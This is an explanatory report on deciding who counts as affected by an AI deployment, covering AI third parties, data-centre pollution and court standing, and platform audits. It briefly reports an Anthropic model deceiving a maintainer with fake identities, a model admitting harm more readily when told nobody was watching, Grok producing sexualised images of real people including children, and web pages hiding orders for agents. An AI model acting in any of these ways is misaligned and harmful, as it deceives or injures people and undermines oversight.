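Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, relies less on fixed rules. The January 2026 version distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else, whose interests Claude should still care about. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and it should treat instructions from third parties as information rather than as orders it must obey.

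Without that last rule, anyone could take control of an agent by hiding an order in a web page. But the rule also means a maintainer who writes "please stop" can't be sure the agent will. People in this position need a way to reach a human, so a deployer should make its agent identify the deployer and give a contact address in every message.

A deployer should not shorten its list of affected parties just because a developer has published good rules, since a model may not follow them. An Anthropic model deceived a maintainer with fake identities, which is plainly contrary to the constitution's guidance on third parties.

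### Could an AI system be an affected party?

The recipient of an agent's message may be another AI agent. If the landlord's agent writes to a plumber's booking agent, the assessor should trace the effects through the booking agent to the plumber and to any customers whose appointments move, whether or not software can have experiences. Whether the booking agent could itself be an affected party depends on whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

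*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a morally significant kind of agency, and that companies should start to assess their systems for signs of either. If a company runs millions of copies of a system, even a small chance that each copy can suffer may justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

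The first argument against counting AI agents as affected is that there is no agreed test for whether they have feelings. A model that has learned from human writing can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has them. Its answers about itself can also depend on how someone asks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems and that treating them as conscious would distract from the needs of people. A deployer could also use a system's supposed interests as an excuse not to switch it off after it has harmed someone.

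It is also unclear whether the entry on the list would be the model, each running copy or each conversation. Depending on the choice, the number of affected parties would range from one to many millions.

The official forms described earlier all leave out AI systems, but Canada's covers ecosystems, so a form can include something that isn't a person.

For most deployments, it is reasonable not to count AI agents as affected. A tenant-screening agency cannot investigate whether its software has interests, and it has plenty to find out about its applicants. The developers who train the models are better able to study the question, and they should do so separately, so that an uncertain claim on behalf of a system never offsets a known harm to a person.

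### Where to stop

A chain of effects can go on indefinitely. The nurse takes a different flat, someone else misses out on that one, and so on. Hopkins and colleagues limit stakeholders to parties with something at risk, but in a long enough chain that includes nearly everyone. The earlier advice was to stop when the next event would have happened the same way without the system. That works within one organisation, but when the chain crosses several, the assessor often doesn't know what would have happened without the system.

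A more practical rule is for the assessor to ask two questions about the next party in the chain. Would that party act differently, or be better or worse off, if the system's outputs were different? And can the assessor describe that party more precisely than "anyone"? If both answers are yes, the assessor lists the party and continues down the chain. If either answer is no, the chain ends. If the assessor doesn't know, they leave the chain open and write down who could find out. They can also stop on reaching a group already listed for the same reason.

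The questions should cover all outputs over the whole deployment, because a pattern of outputs can affect people whom a single output would not. The table applies the rule to the screening agency, assuming that the landlord's agent asks employers for an extra reference when a grade is C or lower.

| Next party | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who receive money from relatives | Lower grades cost some of them a flat | List and continue |
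| Their children | Some have to move further away and change schools | List and continue |
| The children's old schools | Pupils come and go anyway, so a few moves make no real difference | Stop |
| Employers of applicants with low grades | They spend time on extra references | List and continue |
| Whoever would have rented the nurse's next flat | Could be anyone | Stop |
| People who rent from landlords who do not buy reports | They face more competition if many refused applicants turn to the same landlords | List if the agency has a large share of the local market |
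| Other landlords who may see the report | The agency does not know whether its customers share reports | Leave open and ask the customers |
| Future applicants, if the software firm trains its next version on these grades | Same kind of error, but different people | List and continue |

The fifth and sixth rows show why the pattern of refusals matters. One refusal displaces an unknown person, but thousands may push up rents at the cheaper end of the market, and the assessor can say who lives there. A severity threshold can later remove the slight effects listed, such as the time an employer spends on a reference.

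The rule works poorly for harms spread thinly over everybody. If screening raised all rents in the city slightly, the chain would end at the second question even though the total cost might be large. The first question also allows wishful thinking, since a deployer can always claim that the landlord would have refused the nurse anyway. The deployer should have to give its reason for that claim in writing, and a few calls to landlords would test it.

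An agent with open internet access needs an exception, because the answer may be "anyone" at the first step, and stopping there would leave out everyone the agent contacts. The deployer should narrow the agent's access until it is possible to describe who the agent might contact. Before AISI's July test, an assessor could probably have described them only as "anyone online", which would have been a good reason to restrict the connection.

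## Neighbours of data centres, and the standing tests of environmental law

The invented city's candidate list includes the people who live near the data centre that runs its fraud scores, because the computing uses power and water and makes noise. The city's benefits office never deals with these people. Environmental scientists and lawyers have spent decades working out who counts as a neighbour of a factory or power station. Their methods apply directly to data centres, and their court cases show what happens when people have to prove that something affects them.

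### What reaches the neighbours

A data centre can cause air pollution both on site and at the power stations that supply it. Some sites have their own gas turbines, and most have diesel generators, which staff run during power cuts and tests. The rest of the electricity comes from power stations on the grid, which may be hundreds of miles away. People who live beside a coal plant in another state may therefore breathe more of this pollution than people who live across the road from the data centre.

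Noise from turbines and cooling fans doesn't travel nearly as far, but it can go on day and night. Many sites also cool their equipment by evaporating water, which can strain the supply in a dry town. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them used about 800 billion.

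Higher electricity prices affect the largest area. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed more than $9 billion of the cost of these payments for 2025–26 to existing and expected demand from data centres. Utilities pass such costs on to their customers, including many who live far from any data centre.

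A single circle around the building would miss most of these people, so an assessor needs a separate area for each effect.

### One deployment's share of a shared site

Most deployers rent a tiny part of a data centre that thousands of other customers also use. A simple way to attribute harm to one of them is by electricity:

deployment's share of the harm = total harm from the data centre × (electricity the deployment uses ÷ electricity the data centre uses)

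The city scores 60,000 households a month, or 720,000 a year. If each score takes half a watt-hour, including cooling, the scoring uses 360 kilowatt-hours a year. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts on average uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the city's share is about 1 part in 2.4 million. If pollution from the site's power supply does $10 million of damage to people's health each year, the city's share of that damage is about $4.

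This figure is not worth refining. Even if the estimate of electricity per score were a hundred times too low, the share would be about $400, which is less than the cost of paying someone to check. The city can keep the neighbours on its list and attach the calculation without further analysis. By contrast, a company whose chatbot uses 60% of the same site has a share of $6 million a year.

The formula gives an average, which can mislead when a deployment changes what someone builds. If the city cancelled its system, the data centre would run almost exactly as before. But if a new chatbot is the reason the operator installs ten more turbines, all the pollution from those turbines is an effect of the chatbot. The formula also works badly for noise. Switching off half of a set of identical machines lowers the sound level by only about three decibels, which people nearby would barely notice,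 so it makes little sense to say a customer causes 2% of the noise.

A deployer should therefore do more than the rough calculation only if it uses a noticeable part of a site, if its demand would lead to new construction, or if it can still choose between sites with different neighbours. Otherwise the data centre's operator and the large AI companies are better placed to study the neighbours. They should do so for the whole site, because thousands of negligible shares can add up to serious harm that no single customer would record.

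### Three ways to draw an affected area

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away and across the state line, supply it with power. A lawsuit over these turbines has produced unusually detailed information about who lives near them, so the site is a good test of the three usual methods.

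The quickest method is to count the residents of the census unit, such as a tract or county, that contains the site. The data are free and the work takes minutes. But this method treats everyone inside the boundary as affected and everyone outside it as unaffected. For Southaven, any Mississippi unit would exclude all of Memphis. The choice of unit also changes the neighbours' apparent racial makeup. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, about 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, compared with more than half in the neighbouring town of Horn Lake.

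Distance bands avoid the problem of boundaries. The assessor draws circles around the site, for example at one, three and five miles, and counts the people inside each. If a circle cuts through a census tract, assessors commonly assume that the share of its residents inside the circle equals the share of its area inside. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the radius. A one-mile circle around the turbines would include a nurse who told the NAACP that she wears earplugs at night because of the noise, but exclude a couple about five and a half miles away, one of whom has been in hospital with breathing problems.

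Dispersion modelling replaces the circle with an estimate of where the pollution goes. The modeller enters the amount of each pollutant, the height and temperature of the exhaust, the terrain and several years of weather data. The model calculates concentrations at thousands of points, usually producing an irregular patch that stretches downwind.

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech needed such a model to get a permit for a later set of turbines at Southaven. It predicted that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometres from the stacks, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A circle of that radius covers about 150 times the area of a one-mile circle, although the modelled patch would not fill it.

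Significant impact levels are thresholds that regulators use to decide which effects need closer study, so crossing one doesn't mean that people will fall ill. The NAACP argues that the turbines running without a permit must be worse, because they emit more than four times as much nitrogen oxide as the permitted set would. That is plausible, but the two sets may have different stacks and exhaust temperatures, so we can't simply enlarge the affected area for the permitted set to find the area for the other.

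The choice of method can determine whether a study finds inequality. In *Reassessing Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Environmental Justice Research* (2006), Paul Mohai and Robin Saha compared ways of counting who lives near hazardous waste facilities across the United States. Racial disparities looked much larger when they counted people within a set distance of a facility than when they counted residents of the census tract containing it. The results differ because tracts vary greatly in size and many facilities are close to a tract's edge.

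In an invented example, a site lies at the edge of a tract with 4,000 residents, 20% of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Across the road is a tract with 6,000 residents, 70% of whom belong to the same minority. In a circle that covers half of the first tract and all of the second, the minority's share is (2,000 × 0.2 + 6,000 × 0.7) ÷ 8,000, or 57.5%. An assessor who counted only the site's own tract would get 20% and conclude that the site mainly affects people outside the minority.

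Distance bands are usually good enough for a first list if the assessor tries more than one radius. If the operator has already modelled the pollution to get a permit, the deployer should ask for that model, since it will be better than any circle. Neither method works for utility prices, which affect the utility's customers wherever they live.

### Health costs in distant counties

Tracing pollution from grid electricity to the people it affects requires a larger-scale model. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han, Zhifeng Wu and colleagues, estimates the health effects of air pollution from American data centres, county by county. The team first estimated the pollution from generating the electricity and running the backup generators. They then used a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to estimate how emissions in each county change the air in every other county. From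 that, they calculated the extra cases of illness and early death, and put a price on them.

They concluded that the cost could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. The burden per household could be about 200 times as high in the worst-affected communities as in the least affected, and low-income communities tend to bear more of it. For backup generators in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, they estimated a cost of $220 million to $300 million a year, with some effects as far away as Florida.

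The Virginia figure rests on a guess that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and the estimated cost would rise or fall almost in proportion to that share. County averages also don't show how a family living near the generators is affected. But the model is well suited to showing that a county without a data centre can still bear a large part of the cost, which neither a census unit nor a circle around the site would reveal. An assessor for a large AI company should use both the county and local scales, because each identifies people whom the other misses.

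### How American courts decide who is affected

A neighbour who wants to sue in a US federal court needs standing, and the rules for it come from the Constitution. The Supreme Court worked out much of the doctrine in environmental cases.

In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club, a conservation group, tried to stop a ski resort that Disney planned in a California valley. The US Supreme Court accepted that spoiling the scenery could injure people who enjoyed it, but held that whoever sues must be among the injured. The club had not claimed that any of its members used the valley, and its long interest in conservation was not enough.

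Twenty years later, *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) set out the test that courts still use. A plaintiff has to show three things:

- Injury: a harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either happening or imminent
- Traceability: the harm comes from the defendant's conduct, not from an independent decision by someone else
- Redressability: a ruling in the plaintiff's favour is likely to relieve the harm

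The plaintiffs in *Lujan* challenged a rule about American involvement in projects abroad, saying the projects would endanger rare animals. Two of their members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but neither had definite plans. The Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury.

An association can sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing, the case is relevant to its purpose, and the members don't need to take part individually. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows how modest the member's injury can be. A company had released more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but the Supreme Court held that standing requires harm to the plaintiff, not to the environment. People who lived nearby had stopped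 swimming and fishing there because they feared the pollution. The Court counted this as an injury because the releases were real and the fear was reasonable.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that such lawsuits turn law enforcement over to private citizens. A Court observer quoted in Fortune (2026) says that people who lost cases in which Scalia dissented are now returning, hoping for a better result.

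Fear of harm does not always give a person standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they had paid to travel abroad because the government might be listening to their calls. They couldn't show that it was, and the Supreme Court held that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a hypothetical one.

Showing that a group probably includes someone affected may not be enough to give it standing. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that let the US Forest Service approve some small projects without public comment. The Sierra Club had more than 700,000 members, so some of them very likely used an affected forest. The majority still required the groups to name a member whom a particular project would harm.

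The case closest to AI is about credit reporting, not the environment. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer saw the alert and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 others with false alerts.

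In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had standing for their main claim, that TransUnion had failed to take reasonable care over accuracy. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen it. The majority compared this to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. It said a risk of future harm might justify an order to stop, but not damages. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that it was hardly speculative that the alerts would reach someone, because credit reporting companies are in the business of selling reports.

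### NAACP v. xAI

In July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install gas turbines at Southaven. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months. By December there were 27 turbines at Southaven.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation in the United States, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. They asked the court to stop the turbines until the companies had permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation.

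The NAACP alleges that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. A site that can emit 250 tons a year of one regulated pollutant generally counts as a major source under the rules that apply there. The next largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the comparison year.

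These figures are estimates of what the turbines could release, not measured emissions. Thermal images from October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running, so actual emissions may have been lower. But the number of turbines has since grown. The NAACP counted 33 in April, and by October there were 69, as Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Any affected area drawn for the original 27 turbines would have been out of date by October.

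To establish constitutional standing, the NAACP named six members who live or spend time near the site, and it argues in its May brief that they meet the three-part test in *Lujan*. The members breathe the exhaust and have changed their habits because of it. The couple five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives over less often. The NAACP traces these injuries to the turbines by showing that the members live where the pollution goes, and argues that an order to stop or control the turbines would relieve the injuries. Much of this argument follows *Laidlaw*, under which none of the six has to prove that the turbines have already made them ill.

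Six people are enough for a lawsuit, but they are a tiny part of the affected population. The NAACP says tens of thousands of people live, work, study or worship in the immediate area. Earthjustice, one of the groups that represent the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is about a mile away.

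In June the US Department of Justice tried to end the case. It argued that its right to join a citizen's lawsuit includes a right to dismiss it, and called the data centre a matter of national security. In October xAI supported a government request for the appeals court to pause the case, and told the judges that the US military relies on xAI's chatbot Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

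Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it. According to Lin, Brown reasoned that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act.

On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss. The company had relied on the regulator's letter, but she held that the letter did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI had also argued that the NAACP couldn't sue on behalf of its members (Route Fifty, 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*), but Brown found that the NAACP has statutory standing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

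A plaintiff has statutory standing if a particular law allows them to sue. The Clean Air Act allows "any person" to do so. Plaintiffs also need constitutional standing, which requires an injury and which Congress cannot remove. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a passage in which Brown gives three reasons for letting the claims proceed, none of which is a finding that the turbines have injured anybody: statutory standing, the status of the turbines, and the constitutionality of citizen suits.

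| Question | What the NAACP alleges or argues | What the judge decided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Clean Air Act let the NAACP sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Do citizen suits violate the Constitution? | No | No |
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources? | No | No |
| How much do the turbines emit? | Up to about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from the first 27 | Not decided |
| Have they harmed the members? | Yes, through exposure, worry and changed habits | Not decided |
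| Did the companies break the law? | Yes | Not decided |

Constitutional standing may still be a problem. A court can return to it at any stage, and *Lujan* requires stronger evidence as a case proceeds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the appeals court for this region has recently looked closely at standing in environmental citizen suits. But the members' statements look strong under *Laidlaw*, because the members live near a source that is undoubtedly running.

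### The residents' noise suits

Three residents of DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, filed a separate lawsuit over the noise in June 2026, according to WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven* (2026). They want to represent a class of local residents, meaning a group of people with similar claims that a court can decide together. *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the proposed class at 10,000 people, a little under a fifth of Southaven's population. The residents say the noise has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

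In September, lawyers filed another proposed class action, this one in Tennessee, for residents of southern Memphis. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026), the suit covers noise and vibration from the data centres as well as from the turbines. The same complex therefore has one proposed class on each side of the state line.

Each class is defined by where people live, which is practical because a court can check an address, but it leaves out people who only work or study nearby. Someone who works night shifts at a warehouse next to the turbines but lives ten miles away hears the noise as much as any resident. Children at a nearby school may hear it all day. An assessor who copied the class definition would miss the worker and any of the children who live outside the area. The NAACP's description of its members as people who live, work, worship, study or relax near the plant is a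 better model for a list of affected people.

A class can also be too wide. Not everyone within a boundary hears the same noise, and *TransUnion* requires every class member to have standing before receiving damages. Sound measurements at a sample of homes would help to decide where to draw the boundary.

### Who is heard before a decision

Standing matters once a dispute has begun, but the Aarhus Convention gives people rights earlier, while officials are still making environmental decisions. Parties to the 1998 treaty include the EU and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The convention defines the "public concerned" as those "affected or likely to be affected by, or having an interest in" a decision. Environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law automatically count as having an interest.

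The Sierra Club would probably have passed this test in 1972 without mentioning any hikers. In 2011 the EU's highest court applied the same principle to a coal power station at Lünen in Germany. German law had let environmental groups sue only over rules that protect individuals' rights, which left many rules about nature without anyone to enforce them. The court ruled that the groups could rely on those rules too.

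The Convention also forbids discrimination by citizenship or place of residence. If a similar rule applied to Southaven, officials in Mississippi could not disregard Memphis residents for living in another state. Because the Convention covers only environmental decisions, it would not help people refused a loan by an AI system running in a data centre, though it would help the neighbours of a large power station built for that data centre.

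The closest American equivalent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed what those studies must cover. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The board's report was more than 3,600 pages long, but a lower court wanted more analysis of the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

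The Supreme Court disagreed, without dissent. It held that an agency may leave out the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if those projects are foreseeable, and that judges should generally defer to the agency on how far its review should extend. The project's own effects still count even when they occur far away, and the Court gave the example of emissions that travel downwind and predictably pollute other areas.

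After *Seven County*, a federal agency deciding whether to approve a data centre on public land would still have to consider smoke from the site's own turbines that drifts into the next county. It could probably leave out a gas field that another company expands to supply those turbines. The families near the gas field might then be left out of every study, unless the expansion needs its own federal review. Many private data centres need no federal approval, so the Act doesn't require a study for them.

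### Which of these tests suit AI harms

Assessors can learn most from how courts treat people who live where pollution lands. The NAACP cites appeals court decisions that accept an injury as traceable to a plant if the plant emits a harmful substance and the person lives where that substance reaches. The person doesn't have to prove which turbine polluted the air they breathed. For an AI system, the equivalent group is everyone whose case went through it while it had a certain fault. If the city learns that the system's scores were too high for people with irregular wages between March and June, all such claimants from those months belong on the list, without having to show that their own scores were wrong.

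*Laidlaw* also applies well to residents who are entitled to a benefit but don't claim it because of the city's fraud checks. Like the people who stopped fishing, they have given something up because of a reasonable fear. The city can still reassure them, so an assessment shouldn't leave them out just because a court might compare them to the travellers in *Clapper* and call their loss self-inflicted.

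Two other rules are fair tests of a claim for money but would wrongly leave people off a list of those affected. The rule in *TransUnion* would remove any household with a false fraud score that nobody has acted on yet. Before launch, no household has suffered a loss, so the list would be empty. After launch, the rule would still leave out the households the city can help most easily, by correcting the score before a caseworker sees it. Redressability would exclude people whose harm a court cannot relieve, such as a family that has already lost its home to another tenant. An assessor should pay more attention to irreversible harms, because they can only be prevented.

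*Summers* is the biggest obstacle when harms are statistical. Take the earlier example of 10,000 claimants who each have a 1 in 500 chance of a false accusation. If 1,000 of them belong to a claimants' union, the chance that the system will falsely accuse at least one member is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. The union still can't say who it will be, so on the reasoning in *Summers* the probability alone would not give it standing. An assessment can still validly list "about 20 of these 10,000 people" without naming them.

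Traceability is also harder to show for people who never see the cause. The nurse in Southaven can hear the turbines, but a job applicant may not know that software scored the application, which is one reason to notify applicants when it does. When another organisation makes the final decision, as the landlord did with the tenant-screening report, a defendant can blame that independent choice. Requiring proof of the whole causal chain would exclude people merely because a company had kept it hidden.

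*Sierra Club v. Morton* rightly distinguishes caring about a problem from being affected by it. An assessor who lists "privacy campaigners" as affected parties has probably not yet found the people whose privacy is at risk. The wider Aarhus definition is a better guide for consultation.

A screening agency should count the applicants whom landlords turn away as affected, because it chooses which landlords may buy its grades and can forbid them to reject anyone on a grade alone. The limit in *Seven County* may tempt a deployer because it would end the work at the edge of its own organisation, but that case concerned a railway board, which has no power over refineries.

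## Audits of online platforms

It is harder to identify the people a social network affects than to check who lives near a gas turbine, because someone can appear in a picture on the site without ever visiting it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create and to pay outside auditors to check their work. The companies publish versions of the risk assessments and audit reports, so anyone can see how they describe the people they affect.

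### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. People who read posts without logging in count as users, but a woman whose photo someone else uploads doesn't unless she also visits the platform. An app with two million users could make fake nude images of many people and still be too small for these duties to apply.

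Under Article 34, a company above the threshold must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Act lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

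None of these risks is limited to users. A voter who avoids social media is still governed by whoever wins a manipulated election. So although the number of users determines which companies must do an assessment, the assessment should cover anyone in the EU whom the service puts at risk.

Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The preamble encourages the company to involve representatives of its users and, separately, of groups the service may affect. As with the FRIA, the company has no duty to do so, because this appears only in the preamble.

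Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, in which the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The auditor judges whether the company has met its duties but doesn't have to draw up a separate list of affected people. If the company overlooked a group, the auditor will notice only by looking beyond the company's documents.

Outside researchers can help decide who counts as affected. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data that platforms hold privately, and the detailed procedure has been in force since October 2025. Platforms must also let qualifying researchers collect public data. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for failing to allow this, as AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports.

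### How a sample determines who can appear in the results

Auditors and researchers can't examine everything on a large platform, so they take samples. The sampling frame is the list or collection they draw a sample from, and anyone outside it can't appear in the results.

Suppose a platform has 50 million accounts, and people have used it to make fake sexual images of 10,000 real people, 4,000 of whom have accounts. An auditor surveys 5,000 account holders at random. The expected number of victims in the survey is 5,000 × 4,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or 0.4, so the auditor will probably find none. A survey a hundred times as large would include about 40 victims, but still none of the 6,000 without accounts.

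| What the auditor samples | What the sample can show | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Age checks, privacy settings, penalties for breaking the rules | People without accounts, people who have left |
| Posts or images | How common a kind of content is, and whom it depicts | People in private messages and deleted posts, people hurt offline by someone who read a post |
| Test accounts run by the auditor | What the system will recommend or produce on request | The actual victims |
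| Surveyed users | What people experienced, and whether complaining helped | Non-users, and users who don't know that anything happened to them |
| People depicted or targeted | How serious the harm was and what help they needed | Anyone who hasn't found out or doesn't want to come forward |

A sample of images is the best of these for finding out whom an image-generation tool harms, but it over-represents people who appear in many images. Someone who appears in 50 images is 50 times as likely to be sampled as someone who appears in one. The sample could therefore make the harm look concentrated on a few celebrities when many private individuals each appear once.

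The Commission's detailed rules for audits require auditors to consider particular groups, such as minors and minorities, when they choose a sample. This is useful, but an auditor could comply by sampling account holders of different ages and languages and still leave out everyone without an account.

### What the platforms and their auditors have published

X (2025) reports more than 94 million average monthly users in the EU, over twice the threshold. Its risk assessment for the year to June 2025 contains 13 individual assessments and concludes that the company's controls reduce most risks to low or medium. The assessment of gender-based violence is an obvious place to discuss a woman who appears in a fake image but has never used X. However, X describes its responsibility as keeping "users on our platform safe". The summary of who did the work lists internal teams, from product engineering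 to the board, and mentions outsiders only as "external resources", although a later chapter covers consultation.

This emphasis on users affects how X understands child protection. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X's reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. These measures protect children who use X, but not a child whose school photo an adult alters and posts there. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

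Companies' 2026 risk reports discuss AI more than earlier ones did. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the reports published so far and found that child safety and generative AI are now recurring topics in many of them. Google added risks such as people's use of AI to think about suicide and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime, which can also harm non-users, since the victims of those crimes may never have used the app.

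Some figures in the reports are of little use for deciding who is affected. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. That figure doesn't show how many of the videos depict real people, or whether those people agreed. AliExpress, an online marketplace, wrote that generative AI makes fake reviews harder to detect. Fake reviews mislead buyers and take sales from honest shops, including shops that don't sell on AliExpress.

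The sharpest auditor criticism that Scott and Jahangir describe is of Pornhub, which again refused to check every visitor's age. The company argued that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI was clearly willing to contradict the company that paid for the audit. But age checks concern children who watch pornography, not people who appear in it without their consent.

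Regulators also focus mostly on users. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the "rabbit hole" effect, in which its feed keeps recommending similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding matters for other platforms with similar feeds. The people at risk in this case are indeed the users, at least in the first instance.

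The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports, and the Commission criticised Meta for failing to learn from experience. The Commission describes the harm as severe financial losses for users and mentions the people impersonated only as part of the scammers' method. Its suggested remedies include an easier way for users to report advertisements, but none is specifically for people who have been impersonated and have no account.

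### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which shares an owner with X. It has its own website, Grok.com, and an account on X that answers public requests. In late 2025, growing numbers of people replied to photos on X by asking Grok to undress the person in them or put her in a bikini. Plain requests were enough, and Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly. Some of the pictures were of children.

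AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the best description of who was in the pictures. Between 25 December and 1 January, this European organisation collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images and 20,000 images from Grok's account, without selecting for any kind of content. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. In 2% of the whole sample, the person appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal clothing, and a few looked younger than five. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

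Another 6% of the images, or about 1,200, showed public figures. AI Forensics identified more than 350 of these people, so each appeared in three or four images on average. Dividing the number of images of private victims by that average would not give the number of private victims, because nobody knows how often each of them appeared.

About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so many of the women were probably X users who had posted a photo of themselves. They were not users of the image tool, though. Others may have had no X account, since anybody can upload a friend's picture. A list of Grok's users would include the people who typed the requests but almost none of the people they hurt.

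The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced roughly three million sexualised images in 11 days, as Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes* reports. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days, counting only sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods and different people.

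The Center's figures don't show how many of the images were non-consensual, because it looked at the images without the requests behind them. Its total could include images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, nevertheless describes more than three million images as non-consensual, which the sample doesn't support.

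The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. Vergnolle gives this as a minimum and calls the images child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is 0.5% of 4.6 million, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could move that count up or down by about 20, so the true figure could plausibly be between 18,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about people's ages. Even 18,000 such images would be hard to reconcile with the description "low risk item".

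**Whether X assessed the risk first**

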